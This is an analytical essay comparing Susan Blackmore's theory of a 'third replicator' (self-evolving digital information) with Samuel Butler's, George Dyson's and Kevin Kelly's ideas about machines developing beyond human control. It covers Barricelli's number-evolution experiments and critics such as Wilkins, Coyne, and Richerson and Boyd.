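# Susan Blackmore's third replicator compared with Samuel Butler, George Dyson and Kevin Kelly on autonomous technology

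## Blackmore's argument for a third replicator

The third replicator is the British psychologist Susan Blackmore's name for digital information that machines copy, vary and select without human help. She argues that it follows two earlier replicators, genes and the imitated behaviours called memes, that it evolves as they do, and that people cannot control where it goes. Other writers reached similar conclusions by different arguments. The English author Samuel Butler proposed that machines were evolving and might come to rule the people who tended them, first in "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863) and again in the novel *Erewhon* (1872). The historian of technology George Dyson took Butler's title for a 1997 book on intelligence arising in computer networks. The essay *Machine Evolution* quotes the book's line that technology is "enabling nature to exercise intelligence over us". Kevin Kelly,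 a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, argued in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that technology as a whole has tendencies of its own. Blackmore's fullest short statement of her idea, the essay *Temes* (2010), cites none of the three.

### Replicators, vehicles and memes

The terms "replicator" and "vehicle" come from the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose book *The Selfish Gene* (1976) described evolution from the standpoint of genes. A replicator is information that is copied with variation and selection, and so can evolve. Genes are the standard example. A vehicle is the body or product that carries a replicator and is not itself copied directly. A dog, for example, is a vehicle. How well it feeds and breeds determines how many copies of its genes reach the next generation, but its puppies grow from copies of those genes, not from a copy of its body. In the encyclopedia chapter *Gene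 and Meme*, Blackmore (2024) gives an example from her own body. She was born with two fingers fused together, but her children have ordinary hands because children inherit genes, not the finished hand.

Universal Darwinism is the view that any information copied with variation and selection will evolve, whether it is stored in DNA or in something else. Dawkins offered the meme as a second example, after the gene, that already exists on Earth. A meme is whatever people copy when they imitate one another, such as a skill, a story or a tune. Dawkins's *Memes*, the chapter that introduced the word, quotes the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who compared a meme in a brain to a virus in a cell. Blackmore has kept close to that comparison.

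The inevitability of design impresses Blackmore most. If creatures vary, most of them die, and the survivors pass on whatever helped them, then design has to appear, without a designer or a plan. In her TED talk *Memes and "temes"*, Blackmore (2008) had the audience guess her favourite word in that account, which was "must".

She also calls replicators selfish, meaning only that information gets copied wherever conditions allow, regardless of the consequences for anyone else. The blog post *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008), on Neuroanthropology, complained that her talk gave temes (her word for the third replicator) a whole personality, with drives and desires, and scoffed at the suggestion that people had not created the Internet. The complaint about personality doesn't apply to her theory, since *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose* (Blackmore, 2010), a book chapter she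 had submitted in December 2007, already denied that genes, memes or temes have "plans, desires, or intentions". It is a fair criticism of her phrasing, though. She told the audience that people think they choose brain implants and stimulants but "the temes are making us do it", which presents temes as a cause when her theory supports, at most, a description of which information spreads.

### From genes to computers

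In Blackmore's history of life, one kind of evolution repeatedly produces something that starts another. For most of the planet's past, the only evolution was that of genes, which built bodies. Then, perhaps two and a half million years ago, a social ape that walked on two legs began to imitate. Nobody knows why, though a changing climate may have made it easier to copy skills from others than to learn them afresh. Songbirds copy some sounds, and whales, dolphins and great apes copy some actions, but Blackmore holds that only humans imitate widely enough to start a new kind of evolution.

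The imitators could not copy only what was useful. Along with fire-lighting and hunting techniques, they copied feathers in the hair and paint on the face. More memes circulated than brains could hold, and Blackmore argues that the competition favoured people whose brains were better at copying. Those brains in turn supported more memes, a feedback she calls memetic drive. The larger brain was a burden, because it uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy while making up about 2 per cent of its weight, and because large heads make human birth painful and often deadly. By the end of this process, the human body was copying machinery for memes as well as a vehicle for genes.

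Memes then slowly acquired vehicles. For most of human history they had none, since a person who hears a tune and hums it copies the tune itself. The *Dangerous Memes* chapter uses a figgy pudding to show how copying a product differs from copying its instructions. If Frances learns by watching Frederick make the pudding, she may copy his mistakes, but they aren't passed on if he gives her the recipe. Copying the instructions works better, and Blackmore argues that technology has been moving towards it. Writing, about five thousand years ago, made memes last longer. Printing made the copies more accurate and far more numerous. Modern car factories work much as genes and bodies do. A factory makes thousands of near-identical cars from one template, and the cars compete for buyers, whose choices decide how many more it makes.

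Computers are products of the same kind, but they can copy information themselves, and Blackmore argues that they have begun to vary and select it too. She draws from this a general rule that the vehicle of one replicator becomes the copying machinery of the next. An ape that was a vehicle for genes began to copy memes, and she thinks computers, which are vehicles for memes, are now becoming the copying machinery for a third replicator.

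The rule mentions nothing peculiar to Earth, so *Dangerous Memes* turns it into an equation, modelled on the one that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961 for the number of civilisations in the galaxy able to communicate with us:

N = n × fR1 × fR2 × fR3 × L

Here N is that number of civilisations and n is the number of planets in the galaxy. fR1 is the fraction of planets on which a first replicator survives, fR2 the fraction of those on which a second survives, and fR3 the fraction of those on which a third does. L is the share of a planet's life for which the third persists. Blackmore leaves out Drake's term for intelligence because she regards intelligence as something replicators produce. She concedes that nobody can put sensible values on most of the fractions. The equation restates her theory and gives no evidence for it, but it shows where she sees the danger. At each level,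 the new replicator may fail, destroy the level below, or destroy everything, including itself.

### The three-step test

For years Blackmore did not give technological information its own name. She found no principled way to separate a website from a spoken joke, so she called both memes. She changed her mind while writing *Dangerous Memes* and shortened "technological meme" to "teme". Readers kept mistaking the word for "team", so in 2014, according to her notes in *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*, she switched to "treme", with the same meaning, as a small experiment to see which spelling would spread.

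Blackmore did not define temes until 2010, when the roboticist Alan Winfield asked for a definition in the discussion beneath the *Temes* essay. She offered two: "information copied, varied and selected by machine" and "the replicator involved when machines copy, vary and select digital information". Human beings do not count as machines in either. The definitions differ on whether to include a group of small robots in Winfield's Bristol laboratory, which watched and imitated one another imperfectly and chose which of the observed behaviours to perform. These may have been among the earliest independent teme machines under the first definition, but they fail the second because they copied movement and sound, not digital information. Blackmore left open which definition to use.

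Both definitions require machines to do the copying, the varying and the selecting. Blackmore (2009) applies this test to older inventions in *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines*. A printing press copies a book, but an author varied the words, and publishers and readers decide which books are reprinted. A mobile phone stores and sends messages, but people write them and choose which to pass on. A car fails the test because new cars are made from the factory's template, not copied from cars on the street, and because a car cannot copy, vary or select anything. A shared video also fails. Computers make every copy, but a person filmed it, and it spread because other people liked it.

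The search engine was her best candidate for passing the test. The 2010 essay describes how each request brings up a new combination of pages, which the engine's algorithm selects using countless earlier searches and the links between sites. Copying, recombination and selection all take place inside the machine. Still, a person typed the query. When one reader reported digging happily through search results, Blackmore answered that this was not yet a case of temes, because the reader was doing the wanting and choosing. Evolution also needs the selected variants to be copied again, and a page of results that someone reads and closes leaves no descendants. She did not discuss this gap in 2010.

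Computer viruses and worms that their creators have abandoned meet that standard better, because they keep copying themselves with nobody in charge. Blackmore listed them with junk websites generated by software, some anti-spam programs and free-roaming bots. She did not show that new variants of any of these arise and outcompete others without a programmer, and her argument from viruses depends on this.

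### Objections to temes and to memes

Several of the essay's readers thought that temes were only memes in a new medium. Hans-Cees Speel observed that laws, governments and religions also grow beyond anyone's understanding and produce results that nobody wanted, and asked how temes were different. Winfield argued that most of the Internet is human culture in digital form, so a clever idea that spreads quickly on Facebook is still a meme. He doubted that anything in technology was yet powerful and autonomous enough to count as a phenomenon separate from culture.

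Blackmore conceded a good deal. She replied that her intuition had told her something new was going on, but "logic found no reason why" until she went back to first principles and asked what a new evolutionary process requires. Her answer was a new kind of information and a new means of copying, varying and selecting it. By that standard, Speel's institutions are memes, since people do all the work, and nearly everything online is memes too. She guessed that the remainder, which machines handle from start to finish, was "tiny but growing", and asked whether any expert could measure it. Her reply settles what the term means but does not resolve Winfield's doubt about how much in the world it describes.

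A more basic objection is that culture has no true replicators, in which case there is no second replicator for a third to follow. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, whose *Not by Genes Alone* (2005) is a leading account of cultural evolution, argue that cultural variants are not replicators because imitation makes too many errors and people's biases shape what they learn too strongly. They also treat culture as an adaptation that serves human genes, though genes sometimes constrain it only loosely. Blackmore replies in her encyclopedia chapter that perfect copying would leave no variation for selection to act on, and that critics who expect memes to behave like genes have mistaken an illustration for the theory. Human imitation is evidently accurate enough for culture to accumulate.

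To argue that genes do not keep culture on a leash, Blackmore cites work by Hofhuis and Boudry on the European witch trials, which killed some forty to fifty thousand people. They found that in the German city of Trier the persecutors made no money from the trials and whole communities suffered, which suggests that beliefs about witches spread without benefiting anyone. This is good evidence that harmful culture can flourish, but Richerson and Boyd also allow for some harmful culture. The trials are therefore stronger evidence against tight genetic control of culture than against loose control.

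John Wilkins, a philosopher of biology who had once been enthusiastic about memes, replied to Blackmore's *New Scientist* article *Evolution's Third Replicator* (2009) in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), a post on his blog, Evolving Thoughts. He points out that pure DNA in a test tube does nothing. It needs a cell, an environment and a process of development, and this whole system is what reproduces. He prefers to speak of reproducers, material things that cause offspring resembling themselves, and thinks culture evolves with these and almost no replicators. Someone who copies the wearing of a baseball cap backwards, for example, doesn't copy an exact angle.

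In the 2010 essay, Blackmore answers objections of this sort by saying that only some memes are discrete and only some form lines of descent. The complaint about vagueness seems weaker against digital files than against baseball caps, although Wilkins says that computers do not change his view. He does grant that if people make things that reproduce, those things will evolve, and this matters more for the rest of her argument. He refuses only to rank them as the third great step in the history of life, because he sees every new species as a new way of evolving. Her warning about control could therefore still hold if she gave up the word "replicator".

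### How firmly she makes the claim

Blackmore outlined the argument before she named the third replicator. *Why I think the web will alter human evolution*, a 2001 article in Times Higher Education, already described the web as a new evolutionary process outside human control. By her 2008 TED talk she had the three-step test, and she said "we're nearly there" about machines that could pass it. A year later, her essay on self-replicating machines said that temes and their copying machinery "are here now", but also that people still did most of the selecting on the Internet. Her wording in 2010 was "tiny but growing".

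Blackmore's most cautious statement is from October 2014. In *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, Blackmore (2014) asks whether any information yet goes through every step without human intervention, and answers "I do not know". She adds that if such information existed, people would by definition not know about it, except through the energy and computing power it used. That would make her claim very hard to test. But her definitions only rule out people copying, varying and selecting the information, not looking at it, so an engineer could inspect a file that no human had chosen.

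Blackmore no longer expressed this doubt eleven months later, in a September 2015 article for the *Guardian*, which Adomonline reprinted as *It's too late to give machines ethics*. The article says that temes are "already evolving way beyond our control". Her main example is still Google, but she now describes something like the missing descendants: other software can query Google, copy what it selects and pass it on to further programs, and some programs mix parts of others in new ways. She names no particular lineage that evolved like this. Her standard had changed more than her evidence, from the absence of any human intervention in 2014 to the presence of all three processes somewhere in the machinery.

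Later statements vary in how firmly they claim that a third replicator already exists. In the abstract of a 2018 Melbourne lecture, *Memes and tremes from biology to the future of AI*, Blackmore (2018) says she believes the change is already happening, then calls her conclusion speculation. Nguyen-Robertson's *Memes and Tremes*, a report of the evening for the Royal Society of Victoria, describes fully independent copying, varying and selecting as "now a reality", citing advertising software at Amazon and Google and a pair of Facebook programs that drifted into their own language. The advertising software is a doubtful example because it depends on what users have clicked and bought. *New Scientist* published Blackmore (2023), *The new evolution*, in September 2023, and the magazine's contents list summarises it as a warning that artificial intelligence has released a third evolutionary process,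 one "adapting for its own benefit, not ours".

In her 2024 encyclopedia chapter, Blackmore is less definite about whether temes exist. She says they may be emerging, and the consequences she draws depend on that being right. She is as firm as ever that the process can no longer be stopped or reversed. That part of her view has hardly changed in more than twenty years, while her confidence that temes have arrived has risen and fallen. Her wording tends to be boldest in short pieces for general readers.

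### Why she thinks control is impossible

A reader of the 2010 essay suggested that people would gain direct control of evolution as they merged with their technology. Blackmore saw no reason to think so, replying, "You cannot gain control over a vast dynamic process from the inside." People can affect the process without controlling it, as they affect biological evolution through genetic engineering and cloning.

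Blackmore's argument rests on the view, set out in *Replicator Power* (Blackmore, 2017), that one mindless process designs both books and rabbits. A writer recombines familiar words, most of the combinations disappear, and a few get copied. On this view, planning and intelligence are results of evolution, so people cannot direct it from outside, and its power "will not stop because we want it to".

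She also has two more practical reasons. The first is that the web has no centre, and in 2001 she thought that nobody could destroy it without destroying almost every computer and phone line in the world. The second is that people do not want to stop. In *The Next Replicator*, Blackmore (2015) says that we want what the machines give us "far too much not to swap it for our independence". This reason is the easiest to recognise from ordinary life, but it concerns what people are willing to give up, so it shows only that control is unlikely, which is a weaker claim than hers.

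Her objection to the usual warnings about artificial intelligence follows from the same view. The *Guardian* article responded to Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, who had all called for ethical controls, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wants a future superintelligent machine to have goals compatible with human survival. She says they all imagine a machine that could hold values. She expects intelligence to emerge across the whole web of servers, phones and software, much as it emerged from connected neurons in brains, so there would be no single place to install a value. She also thinks the danger doesn't depend on reaching a particular level of intelligence, because information that gets copied will spread whether or not anything in the system is smarter than a person.

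Blackmore has several times compared the future of people to that of the mitochondrion, the structure that supplies a cell with energy. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria that larger cells absorbed more than a billion years ago, to the benefit of both. Biologists call a partnership in which one organism lives inside another endosymbiosis, and the formation of a new kind of organism through the lasting union of simpler ones symbiogenesis. Blackmore asks whether people are heading the same way. They would run the power stations, build the hardware and upload the data, and they would live comfortably enough, having gradually given up their independence for things they enjoyed. They would also not understand the system they were part of. The 2014 abstract compares people trying to follow such a system's thinking to a mitochondrion trying to understand the animal it lives in.

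Blackmore asks whether people might become to machines what mitochondria are to cells. This is one of several futures she has described, and it holds only while the machines need people, as a cell needs its mitochondria. In 2008 and 2009 she looked further ahead, to machines that repair themselves, run their own power supplies and build their own successors, so that people are dispensable.

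## Butler's evolving machines and Dyson's networked intelligence

Samuel Butler asked as early as 1863 whether machines would always need people. He was twenty-seven, a Cambridge graduate who had emigrated to New Zealand to farm sheep, and had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* there soon after it came out. On 13 June that year the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" under the pseudonym Cellarius. R. A. Streatfeild later collected it in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

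### A mechanical kingdom

The American botanist Asa Gray compared inventions with species in 1860, before Butler did. He described a simple boat diversifying into skiffs and sloops as people kept the designs that suited them. In *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines, Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin suggest that Gray was the first to make the comparison.

Butler went further and treated machines as a new kingdom of life, which had followed animals as animals had followed plants. He traced all machines back to the lever, and the watch to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, which it might one day drive to extinction. Some machines, he thought, kept useless parts inherited from their ancestors. In a comic example from his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar identifies the small bump under the bowl of the narrator's tobacco pipe as the remnant of a rim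 that once kept hot pipes off the table.

Butler said that "subservience to the use of man" had played the part for machines that natural selection plays for animals and plants. People kept the useful machines and improved them, which is artificial selection.

Butler expected this breeding to produce humanity's successors. He thought people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would do for machines what intellect had done for human beings. In time, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat people well because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Butler thought machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, though he could hardly imagine how.

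The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler wrote that if anyone called this impossible, it would prove that people were already slaves to machines. But dependence alone does not make people slaves, since they depend just as heavily on crops that they breed and control.

### How far he meant it

Some reviewers took the machine chapters of *Erewhon* as mockery of Darwin, so Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 to correct this reading. He called his theory about machines "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had put it in the novel to show how easily a clever writer can defend nonsense. His target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by comparison with nature.

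Butler had a motive for playing the theory down, since he admired Darwin and feared he had seemed to laugh at him. He also kept returning to it for nine years, rewriting the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel. Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, quotes Butler's recollection from 1880 that he had begun by asking whether living things might be only very complicated machines. If they were, a complicated enough machine might count as alive. Butler probably took that puzzle much more seriously than the forecast of machine rule.

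### The clover and the bee

In *Erewhon*, a traveller finds a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. The treatise that persuaded its people to do this fills three chapters, beginning with *The Book of the Machines*. Its fictional author fears how fast machines are changing compared with animals and plants, rather than any machine that already exists.

In reply to the objection that machines cannot reproduce, Butler argues that people are part of machines' reproductive system, just as the bumblebee that carries red clover's pollen is part of the clover's. Nobody says that clover has no reproductive system because it needs the bee. He adds that a thimble can be made by a machine that is not a thimble, just as a butterfly lays an egg that becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before another butterfly emerges. Nor does every machine have to reproduce, he argues, since most ants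 do not. He describes a steam engine as "a city or society", each part of which has its own specialised makers.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that needing help rules out reproduction, but it overlooks a difference between the bee and the engineer. The engineer works from a design and can change it on purpose, whereas the bee has no influence on what the pollen it carries contains.

The treatise's better argument about control is that people compete on behalf of machines, which cannot compete with one another as animals do. A manufacturer who stops improving his machinery falls behind his rivals and may be ruined. Each person therefore has a reason to go on serving the machines, even if everyone would be better off stopping. Having a human operator changes little. A train driver is able to stop the engine at any time, but he stops it where his employers have decided because he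 depends on them for his living.

The Erewhonians do stop the development of machines, though, by destroying everything invented in the previous 271 years. They settle on that cutoff after a long quarrel over whether to spare a type of washerwomen's mangle. Civil war is said to have killed half the population. In Butler's story, then, people can control machines, though with terrible loss of life, whereas Blackmore thinks nobody can stop the process.

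### Machines as limbs

Between the letter and the novel, Butler argued the opposite case in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), which the *Press* published on 29 July 1865. He says that an earlier correspondent, who was Butler himself, was wrong to treat machines as separate creatures, and that a machine is an extra limb. In his examples, the first ape to carry a stick lengthened its arm, an umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own together. Butler calls a human being a "vertebrate machinate mammal" and argues that natural selection acts on people and their tools together.

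If machines are limbs, they have no interests of their own, and the main question is who owns them. Butler recognized this and joked that rich and poor now differed in body more than the races did, because the rich could afford so many more limbs. In *Erewhon*, a second author defends the limb theory and loses the debate.

The two theories predict much the same thing as long as a machine helps its owner. Their predictions differ when people keep a machine that they would collectively be better off without, which is the case the treatise's argument from competition describes.

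### Butler and Blackmore

Butler and Blackmore both see descent with modification in human inventions, and both expect people to serve the machines willingly, for similar reasons. According to Butler's treatise, most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing more cheaply, and the change will be too gradual to offend anyone's pride. He compares people in that future to well-kept domestic animals, a milder comparison than Blackmore's mitochondria because a domestic animal is still a whole organism.

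In Butler's account, the machine evolves; in Blackmore's terms, it is a vehicle. Workers build each new engine from designs and skills, which she would call memes, and people decide which designs to use again. Butler had no theory of copied information, and he kept the human breeder in the process. The future economist Alfred Marshall removed the breeder a few years later. In a talk from about 1867, which Taylor and Dorin describe, Marshall imagined a machine that built slightly varying copies of itself. The copies best at finding fuel would last longest, through natural selection rather than human choice.

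Butler later turned against natural selection. He came to think that Darwin had left mind out of evolution, and in *Luck, or Cunning?* (1887) he argued that the effort and inherited memory of living things shape them more than chance does. The limb theory was a step towards this view. In 1865 he had already contrasted animals, which blind forces had shaped, with people, who added to their bodies by forethought. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he said the limb theory led him to *Life and Habit* (1877), his first book on evolution. He therefore built on the limb theory rather than the theory that most resembles Blackmore's, which he told Darwin was absurd. His later work gave mind a central role in evolution, whereas Blackmore relies on selection precisely because it produces design without a mind.

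### Dyson's collective intelligence

George Dyson took the title of his 1997 book from Butler. He also credited Butler with foreseeing the World Wide Web, according to *Perfection in grenade throwing*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education. The evidence was another of Butler's letters, signed "Lunaticus", in which Butler looked forward to "the grand annihilation of time and place".

According to the philosopher Peter Suber's *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, the book's thesis is that all intelligence is collective. A brain is intelligent even though none of its neurons is. Dyson thinks that networks of people and machines are forming a larger intelligence in the same way, so he has little interest in the lone thinking robot of science fiction. According to a passage quoted in *Review Darwin Among the Machines* (2009), people have watched computer networks grow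 as a way for humans to communicate, while communication among the machines has grown far more.

Dyson describes evolution as a game with three players: human beings, nature and machines. He sides with nature, but "nature, I suspect, is on the side of machines" (quoted in the publisher's description of *Darwin Among the Machines*, 1998). He means that technology evolves too, and that evolution does not favor living things over machines. Suber found this "important if true" but thinly argued, because Dyson confines the thesis to short reflections at the ends of chapters that are mostly history. One set of experiments in that history bears directly on the thesis.

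### Barricelli's numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian mathematician, wanted to know whether symbiogenesis, the merging of simpler organisms, could have started evolution. In his 1954 paper on the subject, translated in 2026 as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, he argued that Darwin's principle should hold for anything that reproduces and undergoes hereditary change, including numbers. He was thus arguing for Universal Darwinism more than twenty years before *The Selfish Gene* was published.

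Barricelli tested it on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which had about five kilobytes of memory. Dyson records in *Barricelli's Universe* that the first run began at 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953. Barricelli's world was a ring of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a whole number between −18 and 18, according to Rhizome. He filled the first row at random by drawing playing cards, and the computer worked out each new row from the one before.

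In the basic copying rule, a number n in cell i goes to cell i + n in the next row. If that cell held a number m in the old row, n also goes to cell i + m. For example, a 5 in cell 10 goes to cell 15. If cell 15 was empty, the 5 moves without multiplying. If cell 15 held −3, a second 5 appears in cell 7, and if cell 7 was occupied too, the copying continues. If cell 15 held another 5, the second copy would land in cell 15 again, so a number can multiply only when the cell it moves to held a different number.

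The numbers in some groups help one another so well that the whole group reproduces. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) reran the experiments, and their paper, *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, shows one such group: 5, −3, 1, −3, a gap, −3, 1. If a row contains only this group, the next row contains a complete copy and the first four numbers of another. The row after that contains two complete copies.

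Barricelli called such groups symbioorganisms. A second set of rules supplied mutations by deciding what happened when different numbers landed in the same cell. Both might disappear, for example, or their sum might replace them. Over more than 5,000 generations, he saw groups exchange numbers to form new groups and rebuild themselves after he deleted some of their numbers. He also saw parasites that could multiply only next to a host.

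Some parasites consisted of a single number and soon spread so fast that they overwhelmed the more complex groups. Barricelli stopped this by changing the rule so that they could reproduce only once per generation. Stagnation was harder to fix. Within a few hundred generations one kind of group would fill the whole ring, and without collisions between different numbers there were no more mutations. He kept evolution going by using different mutation rules in different parts of the ring and by swapping stretches of numbers between parallel worlds.

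Barricelli concluded in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* that mutation and selection alone could not explain evolution. Most of the new varieties that spread had come from crossing between groups, even though mutations were far more common. The experiments are weaker evidence for symbiogenesis than this suggests, because he had designed the copying rule so that numbers needed partners. They show that cooperation can produce self-copying groups when the rules reward it. The 2009 review goes too far in calling his theory of evolution by symbiosis simply erroneous, since mitochondria did originate in a symbiosis.

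Barricelli's numbers are arguably temes by Blackmore's definitions, because a machine copied, varied and selected digital information without anyone choosing which numbers survived. Barricelli still had control, however. He set the rules, rewrote them when evolution stalled, and could end the simulation by stopping the program. He warned readers against seeing too much life in the numbers, which he said would never be more than numbers by themselves.

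Barricelli thought his groups of numbers needed something to act on if they were to develop further. In 1959 and 1960 he made their reproduction depend on a simple board game called Tac-Tix, with each group's numbers coding for its strategy. On a larger computer in 1963, the players briefly reached the standard of a human beginner and then stopped improving. Barricelli blamed limits on machine time and on the number of instructions the players could use.

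### From numbers to software

Dyson argues that Barricelli's organisms have since spread across the world as software. Programmers combined basic machine instructions into subroutines, and subroutines into languages and operating systems. Operating systems that ran on many machines did well, as did machines that ran popular software. Successful code survived as companies came and went. Floppy disks spread code faster in the 1970s and 1980s, and networks then spread it faster still.

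Dyson raises the objection that people design and copy software. He replies that a program should be compared with DNA, not with a whole organism. DNA needs a cell to reproduce, so a program's dependence on a host makes it more like life. Like Butler's clover argument, this shows that a replicator can depend on outside help to be copied, but not that anything other than people wrote the variants or chose among them. By Dyson's figures, one IBM operating system of the 1960s took 5,000 programmer-years to write and debug, so it would count as a meme under Blackmore's test.

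### Dyson and Blackmore

Dyson and Blackmore both expect machine intelligence to be spread across a network, and both think people might fail to notice it. Barricelli had compared denying that evolution is intelligent to denying that a person is intelligent because no single neuron is. Dyson applies this to machines, and says we can infer little about all computers together from the stupidity of each one. That is a reason to keep an open mind, but it isn't evidence that a global intelligence exists, since most large collections of unintelligent things are not intelligent.

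Blackmore's explanation of the process begins with replicators, while Dyson's begins with cooperation. Dyson borrows from his father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the idea that life may have begun twice, first as cells that grew and divided without exact copying and later as molecules that could copy themselves. On that account, selection was working before replicators existed. He also follows Barricelli in calling evolution a kind of collective intelligence because it searches efficiently for solutions. This gives back to evolution some of the mind that Butler thought Darwin had removed.

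Blackmore and Dyson disagree partly about words, since neither thinks anybody plans evolution. But the disagreement affects what each expects for people. Carriers matter to a selfish replicator only as far as they are useful, while a partnership lasts by serving both sides. Blackmore compares people to mitochondria, whereas Dyson compares genes and digital code to the fungus and alga that form a lichen, and says that each will learn to use the other. Some of the algae in lichens can live alone, which no mitochondrion can. This helps explain why Dyson sounded more curious than alarmed in 1997. Barricelli's parasites are a reason for caution, though, because even in his world of compulsory cooperation they overran their hosts until he changed the rules.

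### What Dyson has said since

Dyson's later writing is darker. In *The Leibniz Archipelago*, the opening chapter of *Analogia* (2020), he divides the history of nature, people and machines into four epochs. The first had only hand tools, and the second had machines that could make other machines. In the third, digital codes began to copy themselves. In the fourth, which he thinks has begun, he describes machines and nature as taking each other's side, with people "still in the loop but no longer in control".

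In *Childhood's End*, Dyson (2019) believes that large computer networks now work by analog means, as brains do. Nature stores and copies instructions digitally, in DNA, but brains work through continuous signals and the pattern of connections between cells. His example, also used in *The Third Law*, is a live traffic map. Drivers report their positions and follow the map, and if enough of them do so, the map controls the traffic without anyone having planned where the cars should go.

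The example shows that order can arise without a central plan, but the company that runs the map still has some control, because it can change the recommended routes or switch the map off. Dyson partly acknowledges this in *Childhood's End*, which says that "no one is at the controls", but also that the new gatekeepers of information "rule a growing sector of the world".

Dyson has therefore moved closer to Blackmore on control but further from her on what caused it to shift, because the self-copying code at the centre of her theory belongs to his third epoch. He now thinks control has passed to analog systems that no program governs.

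## Kelly's technium and what it wants

Like Dyson, Kevin Kelly thinks that networks of machines have begun to behave in ways nobody planned, but he extends the claim to technology of every kind and age. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) uses "technium" to mean all technology and culture taken as one connected, self-reinforcing system. It includes art, law, software and philosophical ideas as well as machines, so *Hamlet* belongs to it as much as the code of a web page does. He distinguishes the technium from a single technology, which people can patent, by explaining that the technium includes the patent system itself.

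Kelly considered calling all this "culture" but thought the word missed the way inventions lead to more inventions. For example, saws cut the handles of hammers, and hammers pound the blades of saws. In a talk at the Carnegie Council on the day the book came out, he held up his phone and guessed that it depended on about a thousand other technologies.

### Wants and autonomy

Kelly uses "wants" to mean the technium's built-in tendencies, like a plant's tendency to lean towards light. He does not believe that the technium is conscious. His most vivid example is PR2, a research robot from the Californian company Willow Garage, which looked for a socket and plugged itself in when its battery ran low. When Kelly stood in its way, it went round him. The example makes the word "want" seem less strange, but programmers gave PR2 that goal, so it can't show that technology as a whole has goals that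 nobody gave it.

Kelly lists five marks of autonomy: self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance (such as securing energy), control of one's own goals, and self-improvement. Anything with one of these counts as autonomous to some degree, and he admits that no existing system has them all. Drones can steer themselves but not repair themselves. Communication networks repair themselves but do not reproduce, and computer viruses reproduce but do not improve. The standard is low, since even a tyre that seals its own punctures would meet it. Reproduction appears in his examples but is not one of the five marks, whereas Blackmore's whole theory is about copying.

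Kelly also looks for autonomy in the global computer network. Engineers can trace most errors in transmitted data to hacking, faulty machines or damaged lines. Kelly attributes the few per cent they cannot explain to the system itself, and writes that the technium "is whispering to itself". But unexplained errors are not evidence that the system has a self. He is more careful about the finding that network traffic now spreads in patterns typical of self-organising systems, and says this does not prove autonomy.

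### A direction in invention

Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, and Kelly calls the technium the seventh kingdom, an extension of the evolution that produced the other six. He thinks biological and technological evolution both have a direction. Both, for example, produce more specialized forms over time. Life began with one type of cell, and the human body has about 250 types. The first hammer did every job, and later toolmakers made separate hammers for breaking bone or pounding wood. An extract on Cool Tools, Kelly's review website, lists thirteen things he expects to keep increasing, including complexity, diversity, freedom and beauty.

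His main biological evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. By his count, eyes evolved independently about thirty times and flapping wings four times. Ben Casnocha's *Book Notes*, a set of extracts from the book, includes his explanation that physics and geometry rule out most forms, while the way genes and chemical pathways interlock makes a few forms easy to reach again. Kelly thinks that inventions recur for similar reasons, and that once the supporting technologies exist, several people will think of the next one at about the same time.

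One of Kelly's examples is the electric light bulb, which had at least two dozen inventors. Thomas Edison in the United States and Joseph Swan in England both had working carbon-filament lamps by the end of 1879. Neither could have succeeded much earlier, because a useful lamp needed a steady current and a pump good enough to remove nearly all the air from the glass, or the filament would burn up. Inventors had both by the 1870s. The bulbs differed in detail, and Kelly claims only that the idea they shared was inevitable.

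On this view, a discovery would come only a little later if the genius who made it had never lived. Kelly quotes Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, who thought someone else would have discovered relativity, but not for at least ten years. Kelly restates this minimum as "maybe 10 years".

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne accepts that simultaneous inventions happen but doubts that they reveal a law of nature. In his *New York Times* review of the book, he points out that inventions build on earlier ones and that inventors have similar brains. This explains the simultaneous invention of the light bulb well, especially since Edison and Swan could read the same scientific journals. Inventions that appeared on isolated continents, such as the blowgun and the abacus, are better evidence for Kelly's view.

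Coyne offers the wheel as a counterexample, saying it reached the Americas and Australia only with people from Eurasia. He is not quite right, because potters in ancient Mexico made small wheeled figures. The idea recurred there, as Kelly would predict, but without the use that made it important, since archaeologists have found no carts. Coyne also complains that nobody could disprove a theory in which only an invention's "conceptual essence" is inevitable. One can always describe that essence loosely enough to find a match.

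Kelly finds further evidence in the steady improvement of computers. Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at regular intervals. Moore came to think that the industry kept up this pace because people in it believed the pace would continue. Kelly replied in his Carnegie Council talk that computing power was already rising on a similar curve before anybody noticed, so belief cannot have started the trend. He added that the curve would probably have looked the same if the silicon chip had come from Stalin's Russia. That is a guess, and it ignores the role of the companies that paid for each new generation of chips.

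### Accident and choice

Kelly names three forces that shape technology and compares them with those that shape a person. The strongest is technology's built-in development, which corresponds to a person's genes. The accidents of history correspond to upbringing, and the third force is people's choices.

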